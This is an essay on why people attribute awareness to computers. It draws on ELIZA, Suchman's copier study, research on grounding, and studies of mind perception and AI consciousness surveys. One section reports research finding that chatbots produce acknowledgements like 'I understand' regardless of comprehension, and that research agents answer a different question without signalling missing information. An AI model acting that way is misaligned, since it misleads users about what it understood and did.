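# Why people treat computers as aware, and what it costs

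## What people attribute to computers

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, especially mental states, to something that is not human. People often do this with computers, thanking them, pleading with them and blaming them, although ordinary software has no awareness of the person using it. In 2002 the software designer Chris Crawford described how his wife would answer "Goodbye" when the program for AOL, an internet service, ended a session with that word. Crawford's neighbour, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering, addressed his computer as "you", especially when it failed to do what he wanted.

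An electrical engineer knows what is inside a computer, so ignorance is a poor explanation for his habit of addressing a program as a person. The puzzle is why people continue to do this when they know that a program is not a person.

AOL's program took its input from the keyboard and the mouse, so it never received a user's spoken "Goodbye." The communicative discrepancy (a descriptive label, not an established technical term) is the gap between what users communicate, as if to an aware partner, and what the program receives and can act on. The gap is harmless in the AOL case, but it matters more when someone types out an account of their unhappiness to a program that looks up single words, which is roughly what happened with the first chatbot.

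### Four things that look alike

People use the word "anthropomorphism" for several different things, and arguments about computers go wrong when evidence for one is taken as evidence for another. One of these is a figure of speech. Someone whose printer jams before a deadline may say "it hates me", but if a colleague asks whether the printer really has feelings, the speaker will say no, because they never believed it did.

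A social response is behaviour toward a computer that follows a rule for dealing with people, whether or not the user believes the computer has a mind. Crawford's wife followed such a rule when she returned a farewell. Her "Goodbye" differs from the remark about the printer because it isn't a claim, literal or figurative.

A sincere belief that a computer has a mind is a claim that can be false. The digital-media scholar Wardrip-Fruin (2008) recounts in *EP 2.2* that some users of the chatbot ELIZA thought it must be close to HAL, the fictional computer that understands whatever people tell it.

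Anthropomorphic design, finally, is a matter of what the makers of software do: they give a program a name, a face, a voice or first-person speech. AOL's "Goodbye" is an example, since a designer chose to put a farewell where a blank screen would have done. (Crawford wanted designers to do more of this, within limits.)

These don't always occur together. A user may reply to a recorded farewell without believing anything about it, and people curse at printers that have no human features. Behaviour is especially weak evidence of belief. To find out what Crawford's wife thought about AOL, someone would have had to ask her or watch what she trusted it to do.

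### Three senses of awareness

The word "aware" also has several meanings. A program registers its situation when some fact about the user or the surroundings reaches it and changes what it does. A phone that dims its screen in a dark room registers the light. Understanding requires more. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the program ELIZA, held in *ELIZA* (1966) that the crucial test is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, and that keeping a conversation going proves little. Conscious experience means feeling something, such as boredom or hurt, and a system might conceivably pass Weizenbaum's test without feeling anything.

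Ordinary software registers a good deal, but hardly anyone would argue that a spreadsheet understands its figures or has feelings about them. Language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that underlie current chatbots, are a harder case. They draw conclusions from what users type, so Weizenbaum's test does not simply group them with spreadsheets. People disagree about whether they have experience. The Computer History Museum states flatly in its text on chatbots that they are not conscious, while others regard the question as open.

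### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for researching conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. The program took its keywords and rules from a separate script, and scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who keeps the patient talking, often by repeating the patient's words.

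A program that plays a psychiatrist can work with almost no stored knowledge. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats.

Weizenbaum explained how ELIZA worked by imagining a foreigner with a good ear but very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. He has matched a template and copied the rest without knowing what it means. ELIZA did the same by using ranked keywords, decomposition rules to split a sentence into numbered parts, and reassembly rules to build a reply from stock words and some of those parts.

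The sentence "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother", from the conversation that Weizenbaum published, shows the whole procedure. The program reads it from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary. Three of the words, "perhaps", "I" and "my", have rules for making replies. The script gives "my" a rank of 2 and gives the others no rank, which counts as 0, so "my" goes to the top of the list and determines the reply. Without "my", the program would have used "perhaps", which comes first, and might have replied "You don't seem quite certain". During the same pass, the program swaps the pronouns, which changes the sentence to "Perhaps you could learn to get along with your mother".

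Next it tries the decomposition rules that the script files under "my". The first of them is:

(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and (/FAMILY) stands for any word that the script marks as a family word. "Mother" carries that mark, so the rule fits. It yields five parts:

1. "Perhaps you could learn to get along with"
2. "your"
3. nothing
4. "mother"
5. nothing

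This decomposition has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation. The next one is a fixed sentence, "Tell me more about your family", so the program prints that. The reply leaves out everything the user wrote about learning and getting along.

The rest of the published conversation shows this rotation. When the user writes that her mother takes care of her, the same decomposition applies, and the program copies part 5, "takes care of you", into the next rule on the list, "Who else in your family 5". "My father" then produces "Your father". Her later remark that her father is afraid of everybody produces the last item, a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. The program produced all four replies by going down a single list in order, though they read like a therapist circling a family problem.

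For sentences without a keyword, the script has stock remarks such as "Please go on" and a small memory. Whenever "my" is the keyword that determines a reply, the program builds another sentence from the same input and stores it. Early in the conversation, the user writes that her boyfriend made her come there. Near the end she writes only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, so the program prints a stored sentence asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Wardrip-Fruin calls this reply "nothing but a fallback", though it looks like a flash of insight.

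In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout of ELIZA's code in Weizenbaum's archive at MIT and getting the program running again on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer he had used. The recovered code differs in small ways from his paper. For example, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) report that the word "but" marks off a phrase just as a comma does.

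The conversation itself is less reliable evidence. Berry and Ciston (2024), who work on the program's history, compared several versions of the conversation and found signs of hand editing before publication. In a version dated March 1965, the user hopes to get along with "father", and there is no mention of a mother. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one session. The published text is better read as a demonstration of what the rules could do with favourable input than as a record of one person's session.

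### How people reacted, and what Weizenbaum made of it

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers. A user who thinks a person is typing is mistaken about who is there, which is different from attributing a mind to a machine. The same mistake appears in a story about a vice-president who believed he was typing to a subordinate and grew exasperated with the replies. Wardrip-Fruin notes that many apocryphal versions of the story circulate.

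The best-known story concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that she had watched him work on the program over a long period, asked one day to try it, and knew that she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned and asked him to leave the room. He told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, this time to illustrate how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible used, he takes the initiative, asking her into his office, sitting her down at the keyboard and looking over her shoulder.

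McCarty had seen no citation that gave the name of Weizenbaum's secretary (*Weizenbaum's secretary*, 2023). Berry and Ciston write that their team discussed whether she might be fictional or a composite, but in August 2024 they added that they believed they knew who she was.

Even if the story happened much as Weizenbaum told it, the woman's request that he leave the room is weak evidence that she believed the program understood her. In 1967 he took it as a sign that the program had succeeded in maintaining an illusion of understanding. But by his own account she knew what the program was, and someone about to type something personal has good reason to want her employer out of the room, whatever she thinks of the machine. His daughter Miriam later objected that he had seen stupidity in the scene and missed a human need. The request does follow a rule people use when they talk confidentially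 with each other, so it is at least plausibly a social response.

Weizenbaum told newcomers to DOCTOR to imagine a problem that people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave the role. So some of the intimacy he observed may have been a performance he had asked for.

In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called many psychiatrists around Cambridge "instant converts" who pressed him to develop the program for their field. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, had worked at a large, underfunded state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month, according to 99% Invisible. Colby thought a program with more therapeutic knowledge could help. He could think this without believing that the program had a mind, and Weizenbaum's alarm at the idea isn't evidence that Colby believed it had one.

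Computer scientists came to use the name "ELIZA effect" for the underlying mistake of reading understanding into the output of a program that has none. Berry and Ciston quote two definitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the effect in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. The sociologist Sherry Turkle widened it to a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Both definitions concern understanding and intelligence, so a person can fall for the ELIZA effect without believing that the program feels anything.

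The effect also occurs without a computer. Wardrip-Fruin recounts an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask unseen counsellors yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellors answered at random, but the students made coherent advice out of the answers and explained contradictions away, for instance by supposing that the counsellor had learned more and changed their mind. This is firmer evidence than the secretary story because the experimenter knew there was no advice to find.

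It also fits Weizenbaum's 1966 explanation that speakers credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, and that all of this is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". They keep assuming it until the replies become too strange. He thought this was dangerous because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily people could credit a program with judgement.

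Ten years later, in his 1976 book, he used much stronger language, writing that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A delusion is a false belief, but his stories mostly describe behaviour. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he feared that people who ascribed feelings and thoughts to computers would form harmful attachments to them and put the computers' decisions above human intuition and needs.

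His earlier remedy was more technical. DOCTOR kept the conversation going by hiding every failure to understand, and Weizenbaum wanted programs to show these failures instead. For a new version of ELIZA, he wrote a script that did arithmetic and geometry. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program printed the assumption that a ball is a circle and waited for a yes or no. When a sentence fell outside its rules, it printed "I didn't understand you".

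## What a program receives from its user

Crawford defined interaction as "a cyclic process in which two actors alternately listen, think, and speak". He took the idea from conversation and used the three verbs metaphorically. For a program, listening means taking input, thinking means processing it, and speaking means producing output. A book isn't interactive because it only produces output. Crawford treated interactivity as a matter of degree, so a refrigerator is barely interactive because opening the door is its input, a single switch does the processing, and the light is its output.

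Crawford also thought that strength in one step can't make up for weakness in another. Someone who talks brilliantly but never listens is poor company, and he thought designers often built software like this. He described the computer's ears as "small and weak".

Crawford roughly estimated how much more information a program sends its user than it receives. In a three-dimensional shooting game, the moving picture sends the player at least 10 megabytes a second, while a child pressing a joypad twice a second sends back about one byte, a ratio of at least ten million to one. For a word processor, the ratio is several hundred to one, since the screen changes by perhaps a few kilobytes a second while Crawford types four to six bytes.

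Crawford warned that a count of bits doesn't measure their value. A program that displayed the New York telephone directory in under five seconds would move a great deal of information without being any better than a word processor. He suggested judging information by how much thinking it prompts in the user, and admitted that this was subjective. The 10 megabytes are also raw picture data, and each frame largely repeats the one before. The figure of one byte a second is more informative. The child at the joypad also groans, hesitates and changes plans at the last moment, and the byte includes none of this.

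### The photocopier study

Crawford believed that the cycle is fundamentally the same with a person as with a machine, and that only the details of each step differ. In the 1980s, an anthropologist who watched people try to make photocopies had already found reasons to doubt this.

Lucy Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that the study began after customers complained that a new Xerox copier was too complicated. The machine was large and had many features, but Xerox had advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat who assured customers that they need only press the green button. Suchman, then a doctoral student at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, persuaded her colleagues to install one there and videotaped co-workers trying to use it. They had trouble too, although they were scientists and engineers. Since they had technical skill, she concluded that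 the difficulty lay in the unfamiliarity of this particular machine.

As a remedy, her colleagues were meanwhile designing a program attached to the copier that would guide the user through each job. They called it an expert help system. It first displayed questions about the originals and the copies the user wanted, then used the answers to select a plan, a fixed list of steps. The program then displayed instructions one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, which brought up the next screen. To choose that screen, the program started from the final step of the plan and checked whether the conditions for it were met. If one wasn't, the program went back to the step that would meet it.

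The result could look attentive. Two users copied a page, found that it was larger than standard paper, and started again with the reduction feature. This time the program skipped the instructions for opening the copier and placing the document, and went straight to the Start button. The users expected this because they remembered the previous run, but the program had no record of that run and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass. It went to Start because the cover was closed.

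Suchman videotaped people using the help system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because people working together tell each other what they think is going on. She gave them tasks and left them alone. Afterwards she set out each recording in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it displayed or did in response, and the designer's rationale for this.

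One pair wanted four copies of an unbound document of several pages. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, but this one took the whole stack. The screen told users to load all their originals, and nothing in the recording suggests that the pair read it. Simplified, their session looks like this:

| Users' talk and actions that the machine could not register | What the machine registered | What it displayed or did | Designer's rationale |
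|---|---|---|---|
| They assume that the copier takes one page at a time | A document in the handler | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| They look around for the button and find it on the screen | Start selected | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One asks, "So it made four of the first?" | Nothing | No change | The originals are still in the handler |
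| She takes out page one and holds page two ready | An empty handler | Instruction to remove the copies | Only the copies remain |
| She loads page two as the next page to copy | A document in the handler | Instruction to remove the originals | The originals are still in the handler |

She read the last instruction aloud and answered that she had moved the original and put in the second one. She thought it was the copier's turn to act, but the program would not continue until somebody emptied the handler.

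Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake from the question in the third row, because only a person copying page by page would ask whether it had made four of "the first". But the question was in the column that never reached the program. Suchman concedes that a designer could have added a check on the number of sheets. However, the check would substitute for hearing the question, and the designer would have to think of it in advance.

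She called this kind of trouble a garden path. The user makes a mistake that has the same detectable effect as the correct action, so the next instruction makes the mistake seem correct. By the time the user notices a problem, its source is hard to find.

In a false alarm, the user has done everything correctly but concludes that something has failed. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document and did not know that the procedure first required a single unbound master copy. When one sheet came out, one of them objected that they had got only one copy instead of five. They asked each other what to do and studied the screen, which still showed the next step, although the procedure was going well. Later in the same recording, they decided that the other four copies would come out by themselves. After the copier had been silent for eleven seconds, they wondered whether they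 had to repeat the whole procedure five times.

The silence misled them because they took it, as people do in conversation, to mean that the other party was still waiting for something. Suchman found that users brought several such expectations to the copier. They took a new instruction to mean that their last action had been right, and a repeated instruction to mean either "do it again" or "you did it wrong". But the copier also repeated an instruction when a user's action returned it to an earlier state, which has no counterpart in conversation. This happened when several users closed a large hinged unit after the screen told them to slide a small cover to the left. One pair took the repeated instruction for a new one and therefore for approval, although one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything, "I just banged it down".

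The study can't show how often such breakdowns occur, because Suchman studied beginners and chose tasks she already knew to be troublesome. Its strength is in the transcripts, which set the users' talk beside the few events the sensors detected, so a reader can see exactly where the two accounts of the job differ.

She concluded that user and machine have radically unequal access to the situation. The users had the document, the copier, the screen, their memory of the last attempt and each other's remarks. The program had only the actions that changed the state of the copier, which she later called "a very limited site of interchange". The communicative discrepancy is visible on the page as everything in the first column that isn't also in the second. Mikael Jakobsson's 1997 summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, the book that came out of the study, lists three problems that she drew from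 it for designers: how to extend the machine's access to what the user is doing, how to make the limits of that access clear to the user, and how to compensate for what remains out of reach.

### How people check that they have understood each other

People misunderstand each other in similar ways, but they usually notice within a sentence or two, through a process called grounding. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes grounding as an exchange of evidence that continues until both partners believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

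Her example is an email in which Don proposes that Michael meet him for lunch at a restaurant called Arizona. Sending the message doesn't make an appointment, because Michael's computer may be off, he may not know that Arizona is a restaurant, or he may have a deadline. Don therefore waits for a reply, and how much of a reply he needs depends on what is at stake. He will want a definite yes if he hates being stood up, but can manage with less if he plans to be at the restaurant's bar anyway.

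A reply also shows how much of a message the listener took in. Brennan uses four states that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer distinguished. A listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, may have caught the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may have understood. In one of her examples, a speaker asks whether a friend has any nails, and the friend says, "Fingernails?" The friend has heard the words but misunderstood them, and the speaker clears this up with one more sentence about hanging pictures.

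Listeners often react while the speaker is still talking. A lecturer goes over a point again if listeners wrinkle their brows and moves on if they nod. Crawford's cycle, in which two actors take turns, leaves out these reactions, and a program that receives only finished commands doesn't receive them.

Where a listener would nod, a program may only show a prompt, the mark that it is ready for another command. Don copied a report and then a budget into what he thought was a directory named "public", and got a prompt each time. He had forgotten to create the directory, so the first command made a file named "public" and the second wrote the budget over the report. Both commands were legal, and no error message appeared. Don took the prompts as a sign that his files were where he wanted them, much as the pair at the copier took the next screen as a sign that they had loaded their document correctly.

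Designers have found better ways for a program to show what it has understood and what it is doing. Later versions of the operating system DOS printed "Overwrite file: public?" before the second copy, so an attentive user could tell that the command would destroy something and that "public" was a file. An hourglass or a slowly filling bar shows that an answer is on its way, much as a speaker's "um" does. A telephone system can repeat the command it has recognised. Brennan recommended that programs give evidence of success as well as of failure, and more of it where a misunderstanding would do more harm. A system that has interpreted a spoken command as "delete" should ask for confirmation, but one that has a good record of recognising its user's speech can read out new messages without asking.

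She also thought direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects such as folders on a screen, succeeded because of grounding. Users can see immediately what each action has done. But she used the term "common ground" only for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and wrote of "shared context" when one partner was a computer.

### What language models receive

A user could now ask a language model the question about the four copies by typing it, speaking it or sending a photograph of the document handler, and the model could explain that the copier takes the whole stack at once. When an instruction was repeated, Suchman's users often told the copier "We did that", but the copier responded only to actions. A language model can use such a statement, and it can take a correction in ordinary words. Crawford's figure for input is also out of date. A three-megabyte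 photograph contains as many bytes as his joypad player would send in about 35 days of uninterrupted play.

Suchman wrote in 2007 that her analysis applied equally to the newest conversational interfaces, which is only partly true of language models. The copier detected the page but not the user's question. A model in a chat window does receive the question, but it may have no access to the page the user is asking about.

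*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the problems this causes in a puzzle experiment that paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. In each pair, a helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it from the helper's typed messages, choosing from 24 pieces, some of them much alike. The model was the helper for half the participants and the worker for the rest. In half of the sessions, the helper also received a snapshot of the worker's board after each move.

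Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper had the snapshots, as is also true of pairs of people. In earlier experiments, people who lost sight of each other's work made up for it by talking more and asking more questions. Here the partners asked for and offered fewer clarifications and corrections when the view was missing. One participant without a shared view asked the model "is that right?" It replied that it could not see the participant's progress and went straight on to the next piece. The missing view explains why the model didn't know the answer, but not why it didn't ask what was on the board, as a human helper could have done.

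The same experiment has some evidence about memory. A participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again and needed the same correction. Poelitz and colleagues report that such corrections kept recurring. Their example doesn't settle whether the earlier correction was missing from the model's input or was included but had no effect. They stress that their findings concern one model and may not hold for later ones.

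Records of ordinary use also suggest that models seldom ask for clarification. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat with a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They had a language model label each turn and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Clarifications made up 6% of users' turns and 2% of the models', so the paper states that models clarify a third as often as people. This somewhat overstates the difference, since the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models, compared with 3% with the human assistants, though part of this gap may come from differences in the tasks. Once a user had signalled a problem, the chance that the next turn would signal another rose from about 12% to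 30% in the ChatGPT logs.

The models also produced many acknowledgements, such as "I understand", which Shaikh and colleagues say give a false sense of understanding. In conversation, an acknowledgement is evidence that a message got through. If a program produces one whether or not the message got through, it is as little evidence for the user as Don's prompt was for him.

Shaikh and colleagues then collected about 1,700 real opening messages and tested whether models would ask a question when one seemed necessary, as with "I need to remove a heart." The models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved appropriately in 96% of cases that called for no question and in about 2% of cases that called for one. The researchers sorted the messages by predicting how users would continue, so the 2% depends on those predictions, but it is too low to be explained by sorting errors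 alone.

Newer models send users questions more often, but the rate varies by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models as agents on multi-step tasks with missing details and gave them a tool for sending questions to the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool at least once in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. Training can change how often a model does this. After training, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) responded to 86% of vague instructions with a question, and it distinguished vague instructions from clear ones fairly well.

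Asking helps most when the user has left the goal unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to the agents' questions would raise the success rate on such tasks by about 15 percentage points. Asking would help much less with missing background. Agents broke a task's constraints far more often when the context was absent than when it was ambiguous, and the estimated benefit of asking barely narrowed that gap. This is probably because an agent can ask about an ambiguous phrase it finds in the message, but nothing there prompts it to ask about a circumstance the user left out. The user may not mention it either, because it seems too obvious.

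According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that write research reports can respond to an incomplete request with a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without any sign that information was missing. If the agent doesn't ask for that information, the user may never find out it was needed. This is a garden path in Suchman's sense, but it is harder to leave. Her users got stuck with page two in their hands, whereas a reader can finish a good report on the wrong question and act on it.

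## Why people see awareness in software

Suchman's users treated the copier's silences and repeated instructions as moves in a conversation. In 1944, two psychologists at Smith College showed that people will find motives on much less evidence, such as the movement of a few pieces of cardboard.

### The triangles and the disc

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel describe their film in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). It lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The triangles collide several times, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows it. Later the small triangle and the disc leave the screen together, and the large triangle hits the walls of the rectangle until they break.

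Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and were told to "write down what happened in the picture". Only one kept almost entirely to geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man waited for a girl who turned up with another man.

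A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the figures as persons, so their answers show how much they agreed about the characters, not whether they would have seen characters unprompted. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half explained the fight as two men competing for a woman.

According to The Psychologist, Heider explained in his 1983 autobiography that he had planned the film with a pair of lovers or friends in mind and a bully who intruded on them, so the viewers were partly recovering a story he had put there. Heider and Simmel also ran the film backwards for a third group of 44. All but two again described human actions, but their stories now ranged from a prison escape to parents quarrelling over a child. The agreement between viewers of the original film therefore depended on its particular movements. The reversed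 film is weaker evidence that people see persons in any movement, because the questions included "What kind of a person is the big triangle?"

People can describe a cardboard shape as jealous without believing that it is. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the others, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Describing motives replaces a long list of positions and speeds with a story short enough to remember. Heider later argued that without motives the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) uses that remark to explain why people anthropomorphize.

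*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes another explanation, based on evolution. The psychologist Justin Barrett argued that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution would have favoured people who saw agents too often. This is plausible but difficult to test, and it doesn't explain why the same person sees a mind in one machine and not in another, or only on some days.

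### When people do it more

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that how much people anthropomorphize depends on how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much they want to explain and predict what a thing does, and how much they want company.

People know a lot about people, starting with themselves, and usually very little about how a program works. *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) summarises the theory that people explain a thing in human terms until they have an adequate model of it. The theory predicts that people will be more likely to see awareness in a computer that has a voice or replies conversationally, because these cues bring humans to mind, and less likely to see it once they learn how the software works. Robot experiments cited in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism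 as inference* support the first prediction. People anthropomorphized a robot more when it had a human shape, a voice or gestures.

Because people want to predict and control things, a wish psychologists call effectance motivation, a computer that crashes for no visible reason should seem to have more of a mind than one that works. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds to the driver but may seem to have a will of its own once it stalls and lurches. As this predicts, Crawford's neighbour said "you" to his computer especially when it didn't do what he told it to, even though he was trained as an engineer.

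The wish for company, or sociality motivation, predicts that lonely people will find more humanity in their devices than people with plenty of friends.

### Unpredictable machines

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the prediction about control in *Making sense by making sentient*. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought of the computers as having minds. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This is weak evidence by itself, because someone who already thinks of a computer as wilful may remember more of its failures.

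In three further studies, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to ones that behaved predictably. The researchers also found that brain regions people use to think about other people's minds were more active when participants judged the unpredictable devices. Epley told Chicago Booth, in *Are you looking at me*, that such findings suggest seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". They do suggest that people use the same mental abilities to think about gadgets as about each other. But people also think about the minds of characters in a novel without believing that the characters exist.

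In the most informative study, all participants watched videos of the same robot, and the researchers offered a random half of them money for predicting what it would do. Those offered money anthropomorphized the robot more. Since both groups saw the same behaviour, the difference must come from wanting to predict it.

Waytz's 2013 account of these experiments gives the direction of each result but not its size, so it supports the claim that unpredictability matters but doesn't show how much. He also describes similar findings by other researchers. In one experiment, people watched marbles that a hidden magnet could move. Those who controlled the magnet rarely wrote about the marbles as if they had intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often. In another, people played money games against an unknown opponent and were more likely to think it was a person rather than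 a computer when they lost or received an unfair share.

Seeing a mind in something also seems to relieve the discomfort that prompts people to see one. When Waytz and his colleagues asked people to write about a robot, a puppy, a moving alarm clock and some animated shapes, they felt they understood a thing better and could better predict it after describing it in human terms. Nobody had checked whether their predictions improved, and Waytz points out that the feeling may be an illusion of control.

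### Loneliness

The evidence that loneliness plays a part is weaker. In 2008 Epley and colleagues reported that lonelier people were more inclined to attribute human traits to gadgets. A typical question in this line of research was whether an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper had free will. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* repeated the finding with 178 people and also reported that thinking about a close, supportive relationship made participants anthropomorphize less.

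A larger study then failed to confirm it. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) questioned 885 Americans under a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. They found little or no evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. But people did anthropomorphize gadgets more when they thought the gadgets were harder to control, which independently supports the other motive.

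In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024), who handled the study's review, describes the earlier results as mixed and the new one as a non-replication. One reviewer worried about how low the anthropomorphism scores were. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no free will, lonely people's scores can hardly differ from anyone else's. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt the link for gadgets, but lonely people may respond quite differently to a chatbot that replies and remembers their name.

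Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) looked for the link in simulated conversations. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, one language model played the user and another the assistant. The researchers gave the simulated user a short personality description and measured the share of its messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. An unmet need for company raised that share by 10.2 percentage points over the same user without that description, and a strong wish to understand and predict raised it by 7.6. This agrees with the theory, but a model that plays a lonely person may just reproduce how people write about loneliness. The effects also varied considerably with the model that played the user, and the researchers offer them as hypotheses for studies with people.

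### Why fluent language is such a strong cue

Until recently, anyone who received a relevant answer to an unusual question could be almost certain that a person had written it. The philosopher René Descartes made this into a test in the seventeenth century. He allowed that a machine might utter particular words when someone touched it in a particular place, but thought that no machine could arrange words to suit every situation, as people do. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 also tested machines through conversation. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing didn't claim that success would prove that a machine could think.

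Both men chose language because it is hard to fake across many subjects. Freire and colleagues argue that, because of language models, using words well is no longer a practical sign of having a human mind. But readers still have the habit of treating it as one. A sentence such as "I see why that upset you" ordinarily comes from someone who does see why, so readers infer a mind from it without reasoning about it.

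Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is the experience of seeing a face in a cloud or an electrical socket, and remembering that a socket has no face doesn't stop it. Similarly, a user may know that a chatbot is a program and still have the impression that somebody wrote the reply. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. A socket definitely has no face, but a language model may have some of the abilities that people see in it.

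The sense of talking to someone also lasts longer with a language model. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that it fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a language model. Most people would become suspicious after a few of ELIZA's stock replies, whereas a language model can refer back to something the user wrote twenty messages earlier. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. This reply is fair about feelings but less convincing about understanding, because Weizenbaum's own test for understanding was drawing correct conclusions from what someone wrote.

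Language models also meet the other conditions in Epley and his colleagues' theory. They can give different answers to the same question, most users can't explain how the models produce those answers, and they are available when friends are asleep.

### How many people think that chatbots have experiences

In an early survey, published in 2024 as *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming explained subjective experience to 300 Americans and asked them to rate ChatGPT on a scale from "clearly not an experiencer" to "clearly an experiencer". Of the participants, 67% chose something above the lowest point. More frequent users of ChatGPT gave higher ratings. Conversation with ChatGPT may persuade people, but those who already found it lifelike may also have used it more.

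The 67% would include anyone who thought it very unlikely, but not impossible, that ChatGPT has experiences, because they would have chosen a point just above the bottom of the scale. It therefore doesn't show that most Americans think ChatGPT is conscious, though newspapers could easily report it that way.

Surveys that ask for a plain answer produce much lower figures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, reports that one in five American adults in a representative 2023 survey believed that some existing AI system was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. The question covered every kind of AI, so those who said yes were not necessarily referring to chatbots.

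In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024 and by 2034. The public's median estimates were 5% for 2024 and 30% for 2034, and the researchers' were 1% and 25%.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Result for the public |
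|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | How far ChatGPT is an "experiencer", on a scale | 67% above the lowest point |
| Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues | Whether any existing AI is sentient | About 20% believed so |
| Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues | The chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024 | Median of 5% |

One person could have contributed to all of these figures without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything may pick a number slightly above the lowest on a scale, answer "no" when asked whether any AI is sentient, and write "5%" when asked for a probability. To compare two such surveys, a reader needs to know whether people were judging a possibility, a degree or a fact, and which system they were judging.

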